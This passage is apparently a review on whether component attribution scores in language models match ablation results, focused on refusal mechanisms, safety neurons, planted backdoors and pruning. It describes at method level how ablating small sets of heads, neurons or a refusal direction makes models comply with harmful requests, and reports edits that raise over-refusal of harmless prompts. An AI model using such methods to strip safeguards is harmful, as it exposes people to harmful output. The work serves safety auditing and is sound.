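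The intervention itself can be faulty, so an ablation that contradicts a score is a reason to check both. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes an easy programming mistake in which the experimenter tries to remove one head by zeroing part of the attention layer's final output. The layer has already mixed all its heads together by that point, so this removes part of the mixture instead. With the mistake corrected, the paper reports five heads in GPT-2 small whose ablation harmed a copying task more than ablating random heads or others in the same layer did. The effect held on new data, but the evidence that these heads were specific to copying was not robust.

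### The refusal audit

Eswar and colleagues' 2026 audit is the most detailed test of whether rankings of a language model's parts hold up when those parts are directly removed. It ranks *neuron rows*, the rows of a layer's weight matrix that each produce one number in the layer's output. Setting a row to zero removes that number for every prompt. Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.4 million such rows.

They compared seven rankings on five models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. For each ranking, they zeroed a share of the lowest-ranked rows and, in a separate test, a share of the highest-ranked rows, and measured perplexity on ordinary text. If a ranking is good, zeroing its lowest rows should do little damage and zeroing its highest rows should do a lot. They also measured *rank stability*, the correlation between a ranking based on 8 text samples and one based on 128. The table gives the results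 for Llama-3.1-8B, whose perplexity is 10.6 when intact.

| Ranking | What it measures | Rank stability | Perplexity without the lowest 30% | Perplexity without the highest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | – | 762,000 | 645,000 |
| Magnitude | Size of the row's weights | Uses no text | 1.05 million | 2.03 million |
| Wanda | Size of weights × size of inputs | 0.9998 | 360,000 | 976,000 |
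| MeanActivation | Average size of the row's output | 0.994 | 140,000 | 931,000 |
| LRP | Credit passed backwards through the layers | 0.913 | 830 | 8.32 million |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients averaged from a zero baseline | 0.965 | 98 | 1.40 million |
| Consensus | Average of the LRP and integrated-gradients ranks | 0.945 | 66 | 1.54 million |

MeanActivation ranked the rows almost identically with 8 samples and with 128, but zeroing the rows it ranked lowest gave the model a perplexity of 140,000. Guessing evenly among Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens would do slightly better, with a perplexity of about 128,000. Even with only the lowest 10% of rows zeroed, perplexity was about 8,700 for MeanActivation, compared with 16 for the consensus ranking.

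Rank stability therefore shows only that a method produces the same ranking when repeated. Magnitude is an extreme case because it uses no text, so its ranking would be the same for any number of samples. Yet removing the parts it ranked lowest did more damage than removing those ranked lowest by any other method.

The pattern held in all five models. Zeroing the lowest-scoring 30% left perplexity below 1,000 for LRP, integrated gradients and their consensus, and above 48,000 for the other four. Zeroing the highest-scoring 30% is less informative, because removing even a random 30% ruined every model.

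As a control for LRP, Eswar and colleagues zeroed random rows, taking as many from each layer as LRP had chosen from the bottom of its ranking. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the random rows gave a perplexity of 459, better than the 830 from LRP's own choices, so LRP's success at the bottom of its ranking may come from choosing the right layers. Integrated gradients did much better than the same kind of control, with a perplexity of 98 against 1,301.

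### Acting on the rankings

In the second half of the audit, Eswar and colleagues tried to make four chat models refuse more harmful requests. For LRP and integrated gradients, they looked for rows that promoted compliance with harmful requests more than with matching harmless ones. They lowered the scores of rows important for general language, then zeroed the highest-ranked rows. The MeanActivation version ranked rows by the size of their output instead, which doesn't distinguish rows that promote refusal from rows that promote compliance. This ranking was separate from the one in the table, though it used the same kind of score.

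Llama-3.1-8B refused 48.8% of hateful requests before any edit and 12.4% after the MeanActivation edit, which zeroed only 0.5% of its rows. Zeroing random rows lowered refusal to 38.4%, so general damage may explain part of the fall but probably not most of it. A developer who chose MeanActivation for its stability, hoping to increase refusals, would have removed most of them. Eswar and colleagues write that the edit reduced refusal in all five categories of request, but in their figures refusal rose slightly for legal advice, from 2.4% to 3.6%.

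LRP, integrated gradients and the consensus ranking raised refusal of hateful and criminal requests to between 82% and 95%. But LRP and integrated gradients chose mostly different rows, and only 3–6% of all the rows in their two top-1% lists combined appeared in both. That is about ten times the overlap expected by chance, but far too little to treat either list as the definitive set of refusal rows. Integrated gradients did better in nine of ten comparisons on the two smallest models, while each method did better in five on the others.

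For LRP on Llama-3.1-8B, Eswar and colleagues also tested random rows matched to the edit layer by layer. The table shows those results and the edit's side effects. Before the edit, the model refused about 30% of a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous and solved 51% of the school maths problems in GSM8K.

| Category | Harmful requests refused after the LRP edit | With random rows in the same layers | Dangerous-looking harmless prompts refused | Maths problems solved |
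|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81% | 27% | 78% | 29% |
| Crime | 93% | 26% | 88% | 19% |
| Adult content | 50% | 4% | 68% | 23% |
| Medical advice | 77% | 0.3% | 62% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 56% | 0.5% | 68% | 0% |

The control is good evidence that the choice of rows matters, not just the choice of layers, but it covers only one method on one model, with three random draws per category. For hate, editing random rows reduced refusal below its original level, so the gain is about 33 percentage points over the unedited model and 54 over the control.

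The edited model seldom refused ordinary harmless requests, which could have made the edit look precise, but it had become much more likely to refuse the safe questions in the harder set. Across the LRP, integrated-gradients and consensus edits, over-refusal on that set rose to between 57% and 88%, and the edits for hate and crime lowered maths scores by 22 to 34 percentage points. The LRP edits for medical and legal advice zeroed 10% of all rows and left the model unable to solve any of the maths problems.

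Eswar and colleagues did not test Shapley or Banzhaf scores, so their audit doesn't show how well those scores would do. The same method would work for them, since it needs only a ranking of the network's parts and a way to remove parts.

### Scoring whole layers and then removing them

Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) made the most direct comparison between a game-theoretic score and direct intervention in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*. Their players are the attention layers and the blocks of neurons between them, 64 in total for Llama 3 8B. The value function is accuracy on six sets of questions covering reading, science and common sense. After estimating the scores, they removed each layer alone and measured accuracy again.

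| Model | Share of the total score held by the top three layers | Average loss from removing one top layer | Average loss from removing one other layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29.1% | 29.3% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.0% | 36.7% | 0.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 37.5% | 23.5% | 1.3% |

The scores and the layer-removal experiments agree about which layers matter most. In the Llama models, removing just one top-scoring layer usually reduced accuracy to about chance. These layers are all near the start of the network, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that every later layer depends on their output.

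The agreement is weaker for Mixtral. Its top three layers hold about the same share of the total score as those of Llama 3 70B, but removing one reduced performance by about a third less, and Mixtral still did better than guessing on five of the six tasks. We could not have predicted this from the shares alone. The comparison is also between two groups of layers, so it provides little evidence about whether the scores rank the other layers correctly.

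Much of the agreement may also come from how Zhang and colleagues estimated the scores. They removed at most four layers at once, always neighbouring ones. Each layer's score therefore measures what it adds when at most three others are missing, which is close to a single ablation. With 64 players, a full Shapley value would give coalitions of those sizes only 4/64 of the weight, and would include cases where the removed layers are far apart. Zhang and colleagues argue that leaving out heavily damaged networks preserves the order of the scores. But truncation reversed the sign of D's score in the earlier example of heads D and E, so the order isn't guaranteed.

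Sun, Yu and colleagues use a similar shortcut in *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025). They score each layer by removing only layers within a small window around it, then delete fewer weights from higher-scoring layers. When they removed 70% of LLaMA-7B's weights with an existing pruning method, perplexity was 15.10 with their allocation and 18.42 with equal pruning in every layer. The scores were useful, but they are based on removing whole layers, while pruning deletes only some of each layer's weights. Another uneven allocation might also have beaten the equal one.

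### A score that gets the direction wrong

In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026), the sign of an attention head's score did not predict the effect of removing that head. The researchers studied three versions of StarCoder2, a code-completion model. They sorted each head's attention patterns into types and trained a separate classifier to predict from those types whether StarCoder2's answer was correct. They computed SHAP values for the classifier's inputs, one per head, and then zeroed heads in StarCoder2 itself.

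Removing a few of the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring heads improved StarCoder2's results. If a positive score meant that a head helped the model answer correctly, removing the highest-scoring heads should have made the results worse. The largest gain was 271 more correct predictions in a test on 1,000 completions that the model had originally got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong. Removing many heads from either extreme made every prediction wrong, while removing random heads caused a gradual decline.

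The size of a score therefore gave some information about which heads would have unusual effects, but its sign was a poor guide to repair. As in the experiment by Ostmeier and colleagues, the game was about a classifier, so this isn't a failure of Shapley values for the language model's own components. The gains were also measured on a test where half of the original answers were wrong, which left far more room for improvement than if most had been right.

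### The documented cases

There is little direct evidence. Few studies compute Shapley scores for a network's components and then remove those components. Most that do remove groups, so they seldom test what a score implies about the failure of a single component. None of the Shapley or Banzhaf studies in the table measures refusal. For Banzhaf scores, the only clear case is the pruning of small networks. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) exhaustively compared single and multiple lesions, but in a small network that plays an arcade game. The sharpest failures in real language models involve other kinds of score, but that may only be because few people have looked for failures of Shapley scores.

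| Score | Intervention | Result | Strictly game-theoretic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of image filters (Ghorbani and Zou) | Remove the top 30 together | Agreed: accuracy fell from 74% to chance | Nearly: the estimates left out heavily damaged networks |
| Shapley values of neurons (Stier and colleagues) | Remove the lowest first, with brief retraining | No better than random until about 12 of 40 neurons were left | Yes |
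| Shapley values of BERT's heads (Fekete and Bjerva) | Remove the top 10 for one grammatical construction | Supported three of six predicted groups | Yes |
| Shapley values of Mixtral's experts (Dixit and colleagues) | Remove one expert, or many | Agreed at the top, less closely at the bottom | Yes |
| Shapley scores of XLM-R's heads (Held and Yang) | Remove heads with negative scores | Agreed: accuracy rose by 1.59 points on average | Nearly: at least half of the heads stayed active |
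| Shapley scores of layers (Zhang and colleagues) | Remove one layer | Agreed on the top layers, less well in Mixtral | Nearly: at most four neighbouring layers missing |
| Banzhaf values of neurons (Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues) | Prune a small digit-recognition network | Kept more accuracy than pruning by weight size | Partly: some scores were biased Banzhaf values |
| Regression coefficients of ResNet-50's filters (Shah and colleagues) | Ablate a new random 5% | Predicted the effects with a correlation of 0.65 | Nearly: close to a biased Banzhaf value |
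| SHAP values of a classifier's inputs (*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*) | Zero the matching heads in StarCoder2 | Disagreed: removing a few heads with positive scores helped | Not for StarCoder2's own components |
| MeanActivation (Eswar and colleagues) | Zero the top rows to add refusal | Disagreed: refusal of hateful requests fell from 48.8% to 12.4% | No |
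| LRP and integrated gradients (Eswar and colleagues) | Zero the top rows to add refusal | Both worked, with mostly different rows | No |
| Attribution to heads in Sarvam-30B (Kompella and Mahajan) | Edit the top eight heads opposing refusal | Disagreed: the edit had no effect | No |
| Single-ablation effects in GPT-2 small (Gong and colleagues) | Ablate 11 heads together | Disagreed: the loss was 1.30, against a sum of 0.67 | No |

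## Which safety conclusions need more than a score?

Researchers have mostly used methods other than Shapley and Banzhaf values to find the parts of a language model that produce refusal. Some compare activations before and after safety training, and others train a search procedure to choose which parts to switch off. Their experiments are still the best guide to what a developer should check before acting on a Shapley or Banzhaf score, because any ranking of parts leaves the same questions unanswered.

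### "The top-scored parts are the safety mechanism"

If removing a set of parts stops refusal, the set matters for refusal. Calling it *the* safety mechanism also assumes that no other set could play the same role and that its parts mainly affect safety.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, ranked the neurons of three models by how much their activations changed during safety training. They then copied the activations of the top 20,000 neurons, between 3% and 6% of the total, from the safety-trained version of each model into the untrained version while the untrained version wrote its replies. This recovered more than 90% of the trained version's safety. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect, so the choice of neurons mattered as well as the layers. But the top neurons for safety overlapped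 heavily with those for helpfulness. Giving the shared neurons the activations that helpfulness training produces made the models less safe, so the label "safety neurons" describes only part of what these neurons do.

*SafeSeek* searches for a small set of parts whose removal ends refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.8% to 96.9%. When the search was limited to neurons, removing 0.32% of them raised the rate to 96.1%. Refusal therefore depends on more than one set, and an attacker could end it without touching any of the heads in the first set. In the same study, no harmful request succeeded when about 99% of the network was switched off, leaving only a tiny safety circuit. This is weaker evidence that the circuit produces refusals, because a network with so little left may be unable to write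 a harmful answer.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, tested whether a behaviour has only one circuit. They searched GPT-2 for circuits that pick the right name when every other connection is set to zero, and penalised each search for reusing connections it had already found. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both did the task perfectly but shared 96 connections. Twenty such circuits had 11 in common. Because the search optimises its choice of connections for the task, it may partly construct circuits that the intact model doesn't rely on. Even so, finding a circuit that works is poor evidence that it is the only one.

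The researchers extracted three of the 11 shared connections, and these three could do most of the task alone. They then removed every combination of the three from the full model.

| Connections removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

If we treat the three connections as players and leave the rest of the model active, each has a Shapley value of about 23 percentage points. Removing one causes a drop of at most 0.2 points, far below its score, but removing two causes a drop of over 68 points, well above the 46-point sum of their scores.

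Whether the trio was indispensable depended on how broadly the researchers defined the task. Their circuits for the whole task fell to 52.3% accuracy when they barred all three connections, but they found good circuits without the trio when they searched separately for each of the task's two sentence patterns. Refusal covers far more varied requests than name-picking does, so a part that seems essential to refusal in general may be replaceable for each kind of request.

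The value function also affects which parts seem to be the mechanism. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models before and after the training that turns them into chat models. In all 36 versions, harmful prompts were easier to tell from harmless ones using the output of the attention layers than using the output of the blocks of neurons. But in all 18 chat models, the blocks of neurons did more to favour refusal words on harmful prompts. Whether attention or the neurons ranked first would therefore depend on whether the score measured recognising harm or producing refusal words. Recognising harm and refusing seem to be steps in one process, since resetting the later blocks of neurons to their original outputs undid much of the effect of changing attention earlier on.

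To support a claim that the top-scored set is *the* mechanism of refusal, an experimenter would have to repeat the search for each kind of request with that set excluded. They would also have to measure what else the model loses along with refusal.

### "Removing the harmful parts makes the model safe"

This inference assumes that the value function covers every way the model could do harm and that the edited model still works. *SafeSeek* includes an example of each assumption failing.

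In one study, researchers planted backdoors, hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the prompt, and then removed the parts of the model responsible. One trigger phrase made Llama refuse ordinary requests, and its success rate on new kinds of prompt fell from 100% to 0.4% after the removal. Another backdoor made Llama misclassify news stories rewritten as poetry. After the removal, it still worked on 15.2% of stories from the original dataset and 30.1% of stories from another. A developer who tested only on the original dataset would have underestimated the remaining risk by about half.

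One simplified version of the method reduced the trigger's success rate even further, to zero, but it did so by breaking the model. The model's score on school maths problems also fell to zero, and its score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge was 25.9%, about what guessing would give.

The sign of a score can also point to the wrong parts. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 sparse-autoencoder features with the effects of steering, which changes a feature's strength directly. SHAP scores from a linear model had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effect and −0.05 with its direction. The linear model's own weights predicted direction much better, with a correlation of 0.41. A developer could have used the SHAP scores to get some idea of which features mattered, but not to decide which to weaken.

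Developers can also try the reverse repair and strengthen the parts that support refusal. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) searched six models for heads that attend to harmful words, and for heads and neurons that push the model towards refusing. They doubled the output of the top 3% of both kinds of head, and in some models also raised the output of the top 1% of neurons by half. Even when they redesigned an automated attack to target the edited models, those models averaged about 70% safe replies, compared with 43% for the originals.

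An average does not show the limits of these edits. Under a different attack, which rewords the request over several attempts, the edited Qwen2.5 gave safe replies only 20% of the time and the edited Guanaco only 6%. Five of the six models also refused more harmless requests that look dangerous, and Mistral's refusal rate rose from 31.6% to 48.3%. Stronger edits could also be less safe than weaker ones. When Chu and colleagues changed only the heads in Llama 3, doubling the heads' output gave 99% safe replies under attack, but quadrupling it gave 8%.

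To show that an edit makes a model safer, researchers therefore need to test the edited model's whole replies under attacks aimed at it, and also test it on harmless requests and ordinary tasks.

### "Low-scored parts can be pruned without affecting safety"

A part that matters for safety may score low because the experimenter never measured safety. Most pruning methods score parts by their contribution to performance on ordinary text or to general accuracy, and these scores are weak evidence of how the parts contribute to refusal.

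In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025) pruned channels, which are single numbers passed into a layer's weight matrix, using a general score based on weights and activations. With 30% of the channels pruned, one chat model refused 38% of a set of adversarial prompts, compared with 32% after random pruning, so the general score preserved refusal only slightly better than chance. When the method detected a harmful prompt and kept the channels most active on such prompts, the model refused 57%. The researchers also warn that heavily pruned models can seem less toxic simply because their language has become flatter and less coherent.

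Pruning can leave a ranking for one task mostly unchanged while weakening refusal. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) pruned half of the weights in the parts of two models that process images. They ranked components by their role in answering questions about colour and size, and the top 25 were mostly the same before and after pruning. General accuracy on visual questions fell by about 5 to 8 percentage points, but pruning also caused a sharp drop in genuine refusals. The ranking came from harmless questions about images, so it gave no evidence about refusal.

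Even a score based on refusal can be low for a part that matters later. Prakash, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found evidence that some redundant refusal features stay dormant until others are suppressed. If a developer pruned these dormant features, refusal tests might show no change, but the model would no longer have them as a backup if the others were suppressed.

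A safety conclusion about a pruned model also needs a safety test that compares that model with one randomly pruned by the same amount in the same layers. The developer should repeat the test after any further training or compression.

### "Credit is spread widely, so refusal is robust"

Ten attention heads with equal scores could be substitutes, where any one of them is enough, or they could all be needed. Spread-out credit is reassuring only if they are substitutes.

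Even substitutes are not enough if an attacker can disable them all in the same way. In many models, activations on harmful prompts differ from those on harmless ones along one direction, and removing that direction makes the model comply with harmful requests. Researchers normally remove it at a single point, which affects everything the earlier components have contributed. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) instead removed it from the outputs of individual attention layers and blocks of neurons, looking for a small set that would have nearly the same effect.

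| Model | Components in the set | Effect, relative to removing the direction at the single point | Attack success from changing only the other components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 of 27 | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 11 of 39 | 90.9% | 34.6% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 11 of 29 | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10 of 35 | 100.5% | 17.8% |

The sets contain 28–48% of the earlier components. In Gemma and Phi, the components outside the set contribute very little. In Qwen and Mistral, they carry enough of the refusal signal that changing them alone lets some harmful requests through. Siu and colleagues claim that changing the sets is enough to suppress refusal, not that the sets are the smallest possible. The experiment also doesn't show that the components in these sets could produce refusal by themselves.

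Refusal drew on at least 10 large components in every model, but one intervention still defeated it. The components all contributed to the same signal, so having many of them did not make refusal robust to an attack on that signal.

Training can make refusal less dependent on a few parts. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, found that safety in several chat models depended on a small share of the attention heads. They retrained the models with heads randomly switched off, much as Ghorbani and Zou used dropout on filters. Safety then relied on more heads, and the models better withstood ablation and several known attacks. The method in *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) gradually prunes a model's most important safety neurons during training, so that new ones form elsewhere. This made attacks that disable a small set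 of neurons ineffective, without a second round of pruning aimed at the new neurons.

In both cases the evidence for robustness comes from attacking the retrained model. A developer could run a similar test by ablating increasingly large groups of parts, some chosen at random and some by score, and recording how many harmful requests the model still refuses. Refusal should continue until most of the group is gone if the parts are substitutes, but fail almost at once if they form a chain. Attacks on a shared signal need a separate test.

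### "The ranking is stable, so it is reliable"

An unstable ranking can't support a strong safety conclusion, and instability is common. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that a component's exact effect varies greatly from one prompt to the next, so small changes to the prompts or settings could produce very different circuits. They recommend routinely reporting stability. *Certified Circuits* (2026) goes further and guarantees that a circuit stays the same under limited changes to the dataset.

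But a stable ranking can still be wrong. Eswar and colleagues found that some of their most repeatable rankings did worst under ablation. The results in *From Detection to Refusal* contain a similar mismatch. Chu and colleagues repeated their selection of refusal heads and safety neurons five times on random 80% samples of their prompts. Llama 3's selections were the most stable of the six models, with average overlaps of 0.97 for heads and 0.91 for neurons. Guanaco's were the least stable, at 0.79 and 0.72.

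They then tested whether the heads that detect harm influence the refusal heads. On harmful prompts, they replaced the detection heads' outputs with those from a matching harmless prompt. This removed 31% of the difference in the refusal heads' activity between harmful and harmless prompts in Guanaco, but only 0.7% in Llama 3. The evidence for the proposed explanation was weakest in Llama 3, even though its lists were the most repeatable and ablating the listed parts badly damaged its safety.

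The search's objective can also make a result look stable. In one experiment in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, a method that had to preserve GPT-2's predictions for every possible next word found fairly similar circuits each time, with an overlap of at least 0.34. When it only had to preserve the choice between names, the lowest overlap was 0.064. The similarity in the first case probably came from the stricter requirement, so it was not evidence that GPT-2 has only one mechanism for picking names.

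To show that a ranking is reliable, the experimenter has to test it on new prompts with an intervention that wasn't used to compute it. This means using the ranking to predict the intervention's effect, then carrying out the intervention to check the prediction.

### What to report with a score

A developer might cite a score in a safety assessment, such as the system card that accompanies a new model. Readers could judge the claim if the developer did the following:

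1. **Define the game.** State the components, baseline, value function, prompts and coalition weights, including any limit on how many parts were missing at once.
2. **Give error bars.** These should reflect the choice of prompts as well as the choice of coalitions. Safety results need them too. If none of 100 harmful requests succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 3%.
3. **Ablate the top-scored set together.** Compare it with random sets that take the same number of parts from each layer. If the chosen set does more damage than 19 random ones, luck alone would produce that result one time in 20. With three random sets, it would do so one time in four.
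4. **Look for backups.** Score the remaining parts again with the top set removed, as Conditional Co-Ablation does, and ablate the new leaders along with the old ones.
5. **Measure lost capability.** Test ordinary tasks and harmless requests, and judge whole replies. Huang and colleagues found that after heavy ablation, one model began nearly half of its replies with an apology because it was confused, which a search for refusal phrases could count as safety.
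6. **Repeat on new prompts and models.** The result for Llama 3 in *From Detection to Refusal* would be easy to miss in a study of one or two models.

Some published studies meet these requirements better than others. In 2024, Chen, Wang and colleagues matched their random neurons by layer. *From Detection to Refusal* drew its random controls from anywhere in the network, so its comparison can't separate the effect of choosing the right heads from that of choosing the right layers.

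Most of these checks take little compute compared with the scores, so saving compute is a poor reason to publish a Shapley score without an ablation. Testing one chosen set and 19 random ones on 500 prompts takes 10,000 replies. Even if each reply is 200 tokens long, that is about 2 million runs of the model, compared with the 512 million needed to score 1,024 heads from 1,000 random orders on the same prompts.

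### Scores as a first screen

Scores are most useful for deciding what to test. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs of heads, too many to ablate on a large set of prompts, but the 20 highest-scoring heads form only 190 pairs. Choosing those 20 by gradient score takes much less computation than using Shapley values, but gradients can miss dormant backups, so Shapley values may be worth the extra computation when the developer is worried about them.

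Siu and colleagues divided the work in this way, though with a different score. They first used a quick measurement to discard components whose removal from the set barely changed the refusal signal inside the model. They then chose among the remaining candidates by testing whether harmful requests succeeded, and checked the final set on new prompts.

*FunnelAudit* (2026) gives some evidence on how well game-theoretic scores screen for causes, although it scores the controls in a recommender system rather than the parts of a neural network. To determine which controls were responsible for an incident, it searches for the smallest set of other changes that leaves the outcome as it was but makes a particular control decisive. In incidents where the system had included an item, the control with the highest Shapley-Shubik score was among those responsible at least 96% of the time, and the control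 with the highest Banzhaf score at least 87% of the time. The scores were computed from complete tables of outcomes, so sampled scores for a large network would probably do worse. In some incidents the top-scoring control was not responsible, and only the direct search could identify those incidents.
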